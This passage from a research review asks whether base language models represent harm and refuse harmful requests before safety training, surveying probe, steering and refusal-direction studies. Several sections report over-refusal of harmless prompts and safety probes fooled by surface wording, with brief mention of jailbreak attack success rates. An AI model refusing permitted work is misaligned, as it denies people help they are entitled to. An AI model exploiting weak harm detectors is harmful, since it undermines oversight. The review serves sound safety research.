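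"The Internet's Hidden Rules" (Chandrasekharan et al., 2018) used 100 classifiers, each trained on comment removals in a different subreddit, and identified eight norms that apply almost everywhere, based on comments that at least 96 of the classifiers would remove. Comments that break these norms include personal attacks, misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic hate speech, links to pornography, abuse of moderators, and telling people that they are too sensitive. Another 21 norms applied within groups of subreddits, and 15 applied in single subreddits. Many of these have nothing to do with harm, such as some communities' norms against comments that tell a personal anecdote, cite Wikipedia or only say thank you.

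The norms that nearly every community enforces may seem to be mostly about hurting people partly because the classifiers judged comments largely by their words, and slurs and swearing are easy to detect. If so, a model that learned what communities have in common might not learn something as close to harm as the optimistic reading suggests. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants came out as a violation in only one group of three subreddits. The others may tolerate it, or hostile comments without slurs may be harder for such a classifier to recognise. The classifiers were only moderately accurate, with an average score of 71.4% on a measure that combines missed removals and false alarms. Three annotators also had to work out each norm from ten sample comments without the surrounding conversation, and they couldn't identify one for 32 of the 100 topics they examined.

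Web training data doesn't include these removals, so a model would have to learn the same norms from other text. The study still helps show which norms people care enough about to enforce, and almost none of them concern dangerous knowledge.

### Civility and dangerous help

Forum rules are mostly about civility and relevance, and terms of service are largely about liability. Developers train assistants to avoid helping with weapons, hacking, self-harm, invasions of privacy and abuse. Forum rules and terms of service cover some of these harms well and others poorly.

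| Harm | Where people state norms about it | What the norms usually forbid | What an assistant also needs to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Forum rules, school and workplace policies | Insulting or threatening someone | Whether to write an insult for somebody else to send |
| Privacy | Rules against doxxing, professional confidentiality | Publishing or passing on someone's details | Whether to help a stranger find an address |
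| Self-harm | Rules of support forums, guidelines for journalists | Encouraging it or describing methods | Whether the person asking is in danger |
| Breaking into computers | Terms of service, criminal law, security training | Getting into a system without permission | Whether the person asking has permission |
| Weapons | Criminal law, export controls, laboratory safety rules | Making, owning or selling them | How much chemistry or engineering it is safe to explain |

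Norms about abuse and privacy are probably the most common, and roughly one forum rule in six concerns how people treat each other. Norms about weapons are rarer and mostly deal with possession or careless handling, yet a mistake about weapons could do far more damage than a rude reply. If weak labels work best where norm text is most common, they would work best on the least serious harms.

This gap is wider for norms about sharing dangerous information than for norms about dangerous acts. A law against making explosives applies to the person who would make them. An assistant also needs the norm that one shouldn't explain the method to strangers, which few kinds of writing state. Only one of the 44 norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues identified clearly concerns dangerous advice. Under that norm, moderators of a science forum removed dieting tips, particularly those that promote anorexia.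 The sample did include a forum for people considering suicide, but they grouped it with 42 other communities, so any special rules it had about discussing suicide methods wouldn't show up.

Even so, the missing norm may not be hard to derive. Anyone who understands that bombs kill people and that helping a killer is wrong has most of the reasons not to explain how to build a bomb. Crime reports, trials and novels often condemn accomplices. A model could derive the norm by combining such text with what it knows about explosives, provided it represents harm as something more general than rudeness.

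It isn't obvious that more norm text would align the corpus's dominant concept with the one developers want. In the terms of Yao and colleagues' model, adding another million rules about civility would do more to make the dominant concept stand out than to align it. Canavan and colleagues asked for sexually explicit comments and got toxic ones, which is consistent with a corpus in which offensiveness is the most prominent kind of harm.

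### Whose norms

Norms also differ between societies. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated how appropriate 15 behaviours (such as arguing, kissing and singing) were in 10 situations (such as a funeral, a library and a job interview). Societies that put care and liberty ahead of purity and loyalty were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour considered vulgar, but stricter about behaviour that has bad consequences for others in a given situation.

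In the 26 societies with comparable data from twenty years earlier, people had become more permissive in general but less so about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours. A corpus collects pages from many years, so it mixes older standards with newer ones.

The survey covers manners, and more than half of its participants were students, so it can't show how much societies disagree about poisoning or burglary. Societies probably disagree much less about such serious harms, and they seem more likely to differ over exceptions, such as when a doctor may break a confidence, than over the basic rule.

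A web corpus in English contains less of this variation than the world does. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3% of a sample of C4's pages were hosted in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Many companies rent servers abroad, so these figures understate how much people there write, but the imbalance is still very large. It may make norms easier for a model to learn, because the pages contradict each other less. The model would then learn a mostly American idea of what counts as harm, which weak labels from people elsewhere would have to overcome.

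### What remains to be counted

None of these studies counts passages that state, apply or enforce a harm-avoidance norm. The closest measure is the share of each page format, but a format can contain many norms or almost none. The fraction of norm text that survives cleaning is also unknown. C4's blocklist removed 21% of the corpus, but it may have removed a larger or smaller share of the norm text.

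A direct count would have people label randomly chosen passages rather than whole pages. For each passage, they would record whether it contains a harm-avoidance norm, which harm the norm concerns, whether it forbids an act or forbids telling others how to do it, and whether the violation is still visible next to any sanction. If 1% of passages contained such a norm, a sample of 10,000 would put the share between about 0.8% and 1.2%. Rules against explaining weapons might turn up once in a million passages, so finding them would require a trained classifier and a check on how many it missed.

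The data needed for this are public. Dodge and colleagues released three versions of C4: one before cleaning, one after every cleaning rule except the blocklist, and one after all the rules. Labelling the same number of passages from each would show how much norm text each stage removes. Wettig and colleagues released their labelled corpus, so researchers could also label passages from the formats where norms seem most likely and from personal blogs, where they may be most numerous.

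## Whether base models represent harm before safety training

Counting norm text would show what a model had the chance to learn. To find out what it did learn, researchers check whether harmful and harmless texts produce different activations in the model. Before chatbots became common, they were already doing this with models that had no safety training.

### A direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, studied BERT, a Google model that learns to fill in blanked-out words instead of continuing a text. Google trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The researchers used a version that had some further training so that sentences with similar meanings produce similar activations.

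They looked for a single direction in these activations that runs from things people should do to things they shouldn't:

1. They chose 64 verbs. Some were clearly good ("thank", "comfort"), some clearly bad ("murder", "slander") and some neutral ("travel", "talk").
2. They put each verb into a set of questions, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and averaged the activations for each verb.
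3. They ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction **m** along which a set of points is most spread out. PCA uses no labels, so nothing in this step marked any verb as good or bad.
4. They scored other phrases by projecting their activations **u** onto that direction, score = **u** · **m**, and rescaled the scores so that "kill people" got −1.

29 students at a German university and 234 people recruited online answered questions such as "Should I kill time?" with yes or no. The scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online participants' answers at 0.79. Killing time scored 0.4 and killing people −1.0, so the direction reflects more than the verb. It matched people's answers poorly on some other phrases. Eating meat scored −0.6, though the students were evenly split and the online participants mostly approved. Helping old people scored only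 0.1.

The choice of verbs matters a lot, because a set made up largely of kindnesses and atrocities will naturally spread out along a line from one to the other. As a check, the researchers drew three sets at random from the 1,000 most common English verbs, and the correlations with the students' answers fell to 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. This is a rough test of salience, because the direction of greatest variance is also what pretraining extracts in Yao and colleagues' mathematical model. By this test, the difference between right and wrong is fairly prominent in how BERT represents actions, but not reliably the most prominent. The wording of the questions probably made it more prominent too, since "Should I" already calls for a judgement.

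The direction may also partly track how pleasant an action is, since the good verbs include "smile", "cuddle" and "enjoy". A harder test used 966 pairs of statements, most of which differ by a few words that change whether the act is acceptable. In one pair, someone shoots at a paper target or at a person. The direction identified the better statement in 84% of pairs. Pleasantness explains this result less easily, although some pairs differ in mood.

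BERT was trained on books and encyclopedia articles that predate today's chatbots and contain few forum rules or terms of service. A model can apparently learn a rough distinction between right and wrong without much of the norm text that the abundance argument relies on.

### Harmful and harmless requests

An assistant has to judge requests as well as actions. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) took dangerous requests from three public collections and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write ordinary ones. They ran 500 requests through base and chat versions of models from five families, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. At every layer, or stage of processing, they trained two simple classifiers, a linear one and a small neural network, on the activations at the last token.

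Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than chance. After it, they were right nearly 80% of the time, and a few layers later, more than 95% of the time. They did about as well on base models as on chat models, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models learn ethical concepts in pretraining rather than in safety training.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a more recent comparison, supports this. It reports AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944 for three base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained models built on them. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Most of what a probe can detect in the safety-trained models was therefore present before safety training.

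But these figures don't show that the classifiers were detecting harm. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the dangerous and ordinary requests came from different writers, and language models wrote all the ordinary ones. The two groups presumably also differed in topic and vocabulary. The near-random results before the first layer don't rule out reliance on vocabulary, though Zhou and colleagues take them as evidence that their classifiers can't overfit. At that point, the last position holds only the last token, which is often a punctuation mark. One layer later, the model has mixed in information from the other words, and a classifier could reach fairly high accuracy from that information alone.

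Zhou and colleagues also found a difference between base and chat models. They converted the activations in the middle layers into the words that the model would produce if it stopped there. In the chat models, harmful requests led to words with negative emotion and ordinary requests to words with positive emotion. In Llama 2's base model, both kinds led to the same sort of neutral word, such as "answer". Although the base model's activations distinguished the requests, the difference didn't show in these words. We would expect this under the middle position, because nothing in the prompt introduced a speaker who objects to harmful requests. The method only shows the next word, though, so harm could still affect what the model writes later.

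### Replacing the bomb with bread

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much such classifiers depend on wording. They worked with chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and their probes separated harmful from ordinary prompts with over 98% accuracy when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. Then they tried several controls:

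- They trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases and never sees a model's activations. It reached between 84% and 100%, and mostly over 95%.
- They tested the probes on harmful prompts from other collections. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 99.4% on its own collections and about 0.5% on two others. It called nearly every dangerous request harmless.
- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly called these prompts harmless only 8% to 37% of the time. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.
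- They tested harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", where Python is a programming language. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learn phrasing and trigger words instead of harm. This is convincing, but it is less informative about the models themselves. A chat model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb but explains how to make bread must distinguish the two somehow. The probes learned easier ways to tell the groups of training prompts apart. So Zhou and colleagues' 95% is weak evidence that base models represent harm, but Wang and colleagues' results aren't evidence that they don't.

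*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies such controls to base models. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly outperformed a classifier that used only the words. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper concludes that the probes "only partly" detect something beyond the words, which is probably the fairest summary of the evidence from requests.

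The same paper trained probes on base models from four families and applied them to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The probes worked about as well on those models, although later training had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by up to 35 degrees. A 35-degree rotation leaves a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the original direction, so later training seems to have adjusted the base model's direction rather than replaced it.

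A supposed harm direction can reflect surface cues even more trivial than alarming words. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the instruction largely explained such a direction in 71 of 75 training runs.

### Care and convention

One way to reduce such cues is to write texts of the same length and form that describe different kinds of wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used such texts to study 14 models, seven of them base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The texts covered the five kinds of moral concern that the psychologists listened for in everyday talk, here called foundations: care (the closest to harm avoidance), fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

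The dataset contains 1,325 one-sentence scenes, with between 216 and 242 for each moral foundation and a similar number showing breaches of social convention. GPT-5-mini wrote most of them in the style of an established set, and people checked them. Two invented examples in a similar style are "You see a boy throwing stones at a cat" for care and "You see a man wearing swimming trunks to a job interview" for convention.

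For each foundation and each layer, they computed a difference-in-means vector:

**v** = (average activations for the foundation − average activations for the contrast) / length of that difference

The main comparison contrasted the care scenes with the breaches of convention. Suppose a model's activations were only two numbers. If the care scenes averaged (5, 2) and the convention scenes (2, −2), the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, would give the vector (0.6, 0.8). A new text with activations (4, 3) would then score 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8.

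The new texts were Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Yu and colleagues kept only the posts with one confident label, gave the models the text alone, and compared the scores of posts about each foundation with those of a comparison group. Posts about the foundation tended to score higher in all 35 combinations of the seven base models and five foundations.

However, the differences were often small. The lowest AUCs were just above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The smallest gaps between the group averages were a little over 0.15 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.15 would leave the curves overlapping by about 94%. Typical results were somewhat better, with median AUCs for each foundation ranging from 0.562 for loyalty to 0.611 for authority. The best base model, Qwen2.5 7B, averaged 0.661.

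Even these figures are slightly inflated, because for each combination Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the largest separation on the Reddit posts themselves, and considered only layers where the difference went in the expected direction. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, it went in the opposite direction in a third of the layers on average. After assistant training, that share fell to 4%.

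Still, this was a much harder test than separating bomb-making from recipes. The vectors came from tidy scenes of about 13 words but had to work on ordinary Reddit comments. Wang and colleagues' probes failed badly when only the collection of prompts changed. The tone of the scenes doesn't easily explain the results either, since care scenes averaged −0.07 and convention scenes 0.01 on a standard word-based measure of sentiment that runs from −1 to 1.

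These models probably don't represent harm and breaches of convention as a single concept of what people forbid, which was a worry raised by forum rules. If they represented cruelty and bad table manners in the same way, subtracting one average from the other would leave mostly noise, which couldn't sort Reddit posts as the care vectors did. But it isn't clear how sharply the Reddit test separates harm from convention, because Yu and colleagues describe the comparison posts as "Social Norm" posts in some places and as non-moral in others. If those posts had no moral content, the test partly measured whether a post made a moral point at all.

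Comparisons between foundations are clearer. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, while care and sanctity were mostly separate from the other three. Base models thus seem to represent cruelty and suffering fairly distinctly from disobedience or betrayal. This is encouraging for harm recognition because rules against disobedience are also common in human text.

To interpret these vectors, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are each active on only a small share of text. They ran 50,000 web documents through several models and looked at the features closest to each vector. In Llama 3.1 8B's base model, the features closest to the care vector included one active on text about looking after young children and another active on text about safety policy. In a Qwen base model, one was active on text about public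 health and safety. This fits the idea that safety guidance contributes to a model's concept of harm. But a feature for safety policy may just be active on text about that topic, whether or not anybody is in danger.

### Adding text that breaks the norms

A model might also learn about harm from abusive text. C4's word blocklist removes much of that text, along with many of the rules against it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding such text back. They trained small Olmo language models, with about a billion parameters each, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

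Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. They measured the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other:

*E*ᵢ = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 concepts, the concepts that were rarer in the training data were more entangled than the common ones, and became less so as their data increased. If toxicity shares a direction with, say, slang, weak labels for toxicity will also partly teach a model about slang.

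Li and colleagues trained probes on the Olmo models using 8,960 statements that people had labelled as toxic or not. Probes on models trained with 25% 4chan text were, on average, only about one percentage point more accurate than probes on models trained with none, though the best probes improved more. Li and colleagues say that toxicity became less entangled in the models trained with 4chan text, but they measured entanglement only in the toy network. They inferred the change in the Olmo models from the probe results and from how easily they could reduce toxicity later.

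Those later reductions were large. The table shows how toxic the models' continuations of test prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 plus 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering away from toxicity | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
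| Training on preferences between replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The steering used the directions that the probes found. Models trained on 4chan text wrote more toxic text than the others without treatment, but less after every treatment. Of these treatments, preference training is the closest to what developers do with an assistant. It lowered toxicity by 22 points in the model trained on 4chan text and by less than 3 points in the other. The benefit of 4chan text for steering began to shrink once it made up more than 10% of the training data.

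This supports the idea that a model learns a concept partly by contrast, and that a corpus cleaned of all abuse could make harmlessness harder to teach. It also suggests that explicit norms aren't essential, since Li and colleagues added mostly violations. Chatbot refusals in the training data can't explain the results, because C4 dates from 2019 and the 4chan posts are about as old.

However, the models trained with 4chan text also had more training text in total, and more forum posts. The posts came from a political board that presumably often discusses the same ethnic and religious groups as the test statements. To show that toxicity itself made the difference, Li and colleagues would have needed to train another model with an equal amount of civil forum text about those groups instead. To compare the effects of norm violations and stated norms, they could have trained a third model with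 moderators' notices.

Toxicity is also only one kind of harm. In their only test on dangerous requests, Li and colleagues used an automated attack to try to make strongly steered models comply with 200 of them. The attack succeeded on 46% of requests for the model trained only on C4 and 38.5% for the model also trained on 4chan. With so few requests, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

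### From readable to salient

Even if a probe can read harm from a model's activations, harm may not be salient enough for weak labels to pick it out over other concepts that fit those labels about as well. Probes are a poor measure of salience because they are trained on labels for the concept being tested. Llama 2 7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can fit almost any division of a few hundred examples into two groups. Testing on new examples shows whether the division reflects something real, but probes for minor concepts can pass that test too.

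A probe can also find information that has little effect on what the model writes. Yu and colleagues tested for an effect by adding their vectors to the models' activations and having the models rate statements from a moral questionnaire. The ratings moved roughly in proportion to the amount added in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, including at least 33 of the 35 that involved base models. So the directions can influence a base model's judgements, but this doesn't establish that the model relies on them when nothing is added. A better test would be to remove the care direction and see whether the model got worse at predicting moderators' notices or columnists' verdicts.

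Later training can change how strongly a direction affects the output. Yu and colleagues' vectors had about three times as much effect on Llama 3.1 8B after assistant training as before, but two to four times less effect on the Qwen models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that the parts of a model that produce harmful replies are easier to separate from its other abilities after safety training than before.

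Salience is also relative, so a fair test would compare harm with truth or sentiment in the same model, using the same number of labels and similar texts. Yu and colleagues make this kind of comparison within morality by ranking the five foundations, and authority ranked above care. They don't compare care with truth, and their sentiment check concerns the wording of the scenes, not how strongly the models represent sentiment. Zhou and colleagues mainly compare base models with chat models, not harm with other concepts.

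A direct comparison of harm with sentiment could use four kinds of request, such as these invented ones:

| | Pleasant wording | Unpleasant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Help me write Gran a sweet note so she'll tell me her bank PIN." | "How do I poison next door's disgusting dog?" |
| Harmless | "Help me write Gran a sweet note for her birthday." | "How do I kill these disgusting weeds?" |

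Researchers would finetune a base model on two of the groups, with the poisoned dog labelled "bad" and the birthday note "good". Either harm or unpleasantness could explain those labels. Testing the model on the other two groups would show which concept it had learned. If it labelled the note about the PIN "bad" and the question about weeds "good", harm would be the more salient concept.

Canavan and colleagues' results resemble such a contest, in which toxicity beat sexual explicitness, but insults and slurs are the easiest harms to identify by vocabulary. A test with dangerous requests would be more relevant to assistants. To avoid circular reasoning about salience, researchers could first count how many labels a probe needs to learn each concept, then check whether that count predicts which concept the finetuned model picks up. They would also need a base model trained on text that predates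 chatbot refusals.

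## Whether base models refuse before safety training

A model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones may still answer the harmful ones, so refusal needs a separate test. The simplest is to give base models harmful requests and count how many they refuse.

### A hundred harmful requests

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues ran this test on the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and built each reply from the model's most probable next token at every step. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and also read replies as a check. For comparison, they gave the same instructions to a chat model built on each base model.

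On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The chat models refused 90% and 3%.

The prompts cued the models to reply as assistants, because the researchers formatted each one as a conversation with labelled user and assistant turns. Qwen's base model worked with its chat version's format unchanged. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the researchers altered the format slightly. For LLaMA, they left out an introduction describing the assistant, because it might have helped the model too much. They warn that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's behaviour a lot, and they put little weight on the exact rates. The 48% rate therefore applies to speakers labelled as assistants, and is little evidence of how a base model would respond to a stranger's question about a neighbour's house without those labels.

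### The refusal direction

Kissane and colleagues also tested whether base and chat models refuse by the same internal mechanism. Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to a chat model's activations makes it refuse even harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of instructions to compute a direction for each base model and another for its chat version. Adding either direction to the base model's activations raised its refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%. In Qwen and Gemma, both versions relied on the same direction to refuse, and the researchers conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism these models already had. The results for LLaMA were less clear.

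Earlier experiments had mostly tried the chat model's refusal direction in the base model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, also tried the reverse. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of 100 harmful requests and 1% of 100 harmless ones. Adding its own refusal direction made it refuse 59% of the harmless requests. But adding that direction to the official chat model made the chat model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% when its own direction was added. Du, Li and colleagues report similarly poor transfer for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models that the case for a shared mechanism is based on. A base model can apparently respond to a chat model's refusal signal without producing that signal in a form the chat model would use.

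How well the base model's refusal direction works in a chat model seems to depend on the chat model's later training. Another chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned only to imitate demonstrations, and the direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. That rate is high, although Du and colleagues summarise the result as poor transfer.

They also compared directions for truth, which were very similar in base and chat models. Probes trained on the base model classified true and false statements in the chat models' activations about as well as the chat models' own probes, with differences of less than four percentage points. The scarcity view would predict that models learn to represent truth in pretraining but refusal only in later training, but the two tests weren't alike. In the truth test, every prompt contained four worked examples and asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE", so base and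 chat models had the same clearly defined task. In the refusal test, the models had to answer a request, which chat models are trained to do and base models aren't. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of model four worked examples and ask them to label requests as harmful or harmless.

### What the models had read

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their corpora may contain its refusals. If so, these base models could have been imitating a chatbot. Readers of the post raised further doubts. Qwen's developers haven't disclosed what Qwen 1.5 learned from, but their report on its successor describes synthetic text from earlier Qwen models and examples of instruction-following. Gemma 2's developers filtered its corpus to reduce unsafe text.

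Filtering training data can raise a model's refusal rate without adding refusals to the data or teaching the model a new norm. Suppose a corpus contains 100 requests for advice on burglary, of which 90 are answered and 10 are refused. A model that learns these frequencies will refuse 10% of the time. If a filter deletes 80 of the answered requests, 10 answered and 10 refused requests remain, and a model that learns the new frequencies will refuse 50% of the time.

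LLaMA 1 7B is the best evidence that base models can refuse without learning to from chatbot transcripts. All its web pages date from before ChatGPT, and the rest of its training data, such as books and code, is unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. The model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long, moralising ones of Vicuna, the chat model built on it. In a later note, the researchers credit an earlier paper with showing that the base version of Llama 2 7B also refuses. That model's data ends in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

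### Refusing without understanding

When Kissane and colleagues added the direction from LLaMA's base model to its own activations, the model often gave what they call "incompetent" refusals, saying that it didn't understand the request or wasn't able to help. A method that checks only for opening phrases can't distinguish "I'm sorry, I don't know how" from "I'm sorry, that would be wrong."

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that, before any tuning by the researchers, a model refused all 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger. But a second model, acting as judge, rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and the first model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. The paper attributes the apparent safety mostly to the model's poor Hausa.

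Confusion that affected all requests equally can't explain why LLaMA refused half of the harmful ones. If the three base models refused 3% of harmless requests on average, LLaMA can have refused at most about a tenth of them. Something about the harmful requests must explain the difference, though not necessarily their harm. For instance, they may have been harder to answer, or about subjects on which people online often say they don't know the answer.

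In a comment on the post, one of the researchers guesses that base models refuse so often because people online constantly apologise that they can't help and don't know how. If so, the refusals may come more from help forums than from rules about harm. The two sources partly overlap, though, because people also claim ignorance as a polite way to refuse. For example, someone might tell a stranger "No idea, sorry" to avoid explaining how to open a neighbour's back window.

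### Pythia and the polite assistant

One reader doubted that these were true base models and suggested Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. One of the post's authors then tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a corpus from 2020, and reported the result in a comment. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt added only labels for the user and the assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt began with Vicuna's introduction, which describes a chat with an artificial intelligence assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". Many of these refusals were incompetent, and the model often wrote nonsense when given only the labels.

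Pythia had the same knowledge of harm in both tests, and the introduction describes only who is speaking, without mentioning harm. In the simplest version of the middle position, the polite assistant always refuses and no other speaker ever does. The bare labels would then have given this assistant a 0.13 probability of being the speaker, and the introduction would have raised it to 1. On this reading, Pythia already had the knowledge of harm and the ability to refuse, and lacked only a prompt that made the polite assistant likely. This is consistent with the idea that a chat model's assistant is a character drawn from pretraining.

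However, this is one informal test of one weak model, and the comment gives no figures for harmless requests. If Pythia also refused to write a birthday message after the introduction, the 100% refusal rate wouldn't show that it was avoiding harm. In text from 2020, an AI assistant was probably most often a voice assistant such as Siri, which is known for apologising that it can't help. The introduction may have led Pythia to imitate an assistant that is unable to help rather than one that objects to poisoning. Another reader searched the Pile for refusals like Pythia's and found none, so the model may have assembled them from other material, but an informal search could easily miss some examples.

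Repeating the test with harmless requests and with other speakers, such as a polite pharmacist and a polite henchman, would take little effort. If the pharmacist refused only dangerous requests and the henchman refused hardly any, the refusals would reflect what the model learned about these characters' attitudes to harm. If every speaker apologised in response to every request, politeness would be the better explanation.

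### Base models with published data

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, later tested the base model of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They gave it 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, such as a question about killing a Python process. They used bare labels for the user and the assistant, sampled eight replies to each prompt, and had a classifier judge each whole reply. The model refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones.

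This is better evidence than a count of opening phrases. It also makes alarming vocabulary a less likely explanation, because the safe prompts contain it too. Probes on other base models had flagged 29% to 42% of safe prompts with such vocabulary. A base model's response to a request can apparently track harm more closely than a probe's classification does, although the models and prompts differed.

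The published data also show that Olmo 3's base model was trained on assistant-style text. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, after the main stage of pretraining, the developers trained the base model on another 100 billion tokens of selected text. Of these, 1.1% come from a collection made for training assistants and another 5% from an older set of instructions and answers. The mix also includes reasoning written by other language models. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from the model's training sources in which a paragraph begins with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". When asked how to commit a massacre, the base model used standard chatbot wording, saying it was sorry but couldn't assist with that. Some developers add refusal dialogues on purpose, as in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). So although Olmo 3's base model only predicts text, its behavior doesn't show what a model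 would learn from human text alone.

Olmo's refusal rate depended heavily on how its reply began. When the researchers supplied "I'm sorry" as the first words, Olmo refused 99.4% of the unsafe prompts, but also 89.1% of the safe ones. With a paragraph break followed by "Okay", it refused 81.9% of the unsafe prompts and 4.2% of the safe ones. With "Okay" on the same line as the assistant's label, it refused only 38.2% of the unsafe prompts. In the 100 billion tokens of selected text, "Okay" opens 83% of the reasoning written by other models, and after the paragraph break Olmo began to reason about what the user was asking. The same opening made two Qwen3 base models refuse unsafe prompts less often. So what a model has learned about harm affects its reply only in some kinds of text, and a cue as small as a paragraph break can determine which kind it writes.

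At least one base model refuses less often. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found little refusal in the base version of OLMo 2 1B, while versions from later stages of training refused nearly everything harmful. That model is much smaller than Olmo 3 7B and had different training data, and either difference could explain the lower refusal rate.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed Olmo 3 through training to see when its refusal direction forms. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the finished chat model's, about twice the upper end of the range expected by chance (0.070), so the two are related, but only weakly. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 late stages of pretraining. Chat training seems to have built most of the refusal mechanism, even though the base model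 already refused more than half of the unsafe prompts in the other experiment.

Directions that separate moral from neutral texts changed much less across assistant training, with a figure of 0.757 against 0.155 for refusal. The paper contrasts 0.155 with 0.999 instead, but 0.999 comes from comparing moral directions within pretraining. The moral texts may also have been too easy to tell from neutral ones, perhaps by wording alone, since a probe separated them with 100% accuracy at all 25 stages of training. Together with Llama's results, this single-author preprint makes it less likely that chat training generally just strengthens a refusal mechanism that pretraining has already built.

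### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Researchers usually compute the refusal direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, so despite its name, it could represent the harm, the decision to refuse, or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two in three chat models by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

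The researchers examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the marker that hands the conversation to the assistant. At the end of the request, the mistakes mostly clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the end of the prompt they clustered by whether the model refused. The models also refused less often without that marker. Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests, for example, fell from 96% to 58.9%. The decision to refuse thus seems to form largely just before the assistant responds.

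A further experiment tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things. The researchers added a question asking whether the user's request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, where the right answer is "No", adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the models' judgement, pushing them towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction, which mainly made the models refuse, generally left the answer at "No".

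The researchers then built a simple detector that labels a request harmful if its activations resemble those of known harmful requests more than those of harmless ones. The table shows how often the detector correctly labeled requests that the models had handled wrongly.

| Chat model | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
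| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

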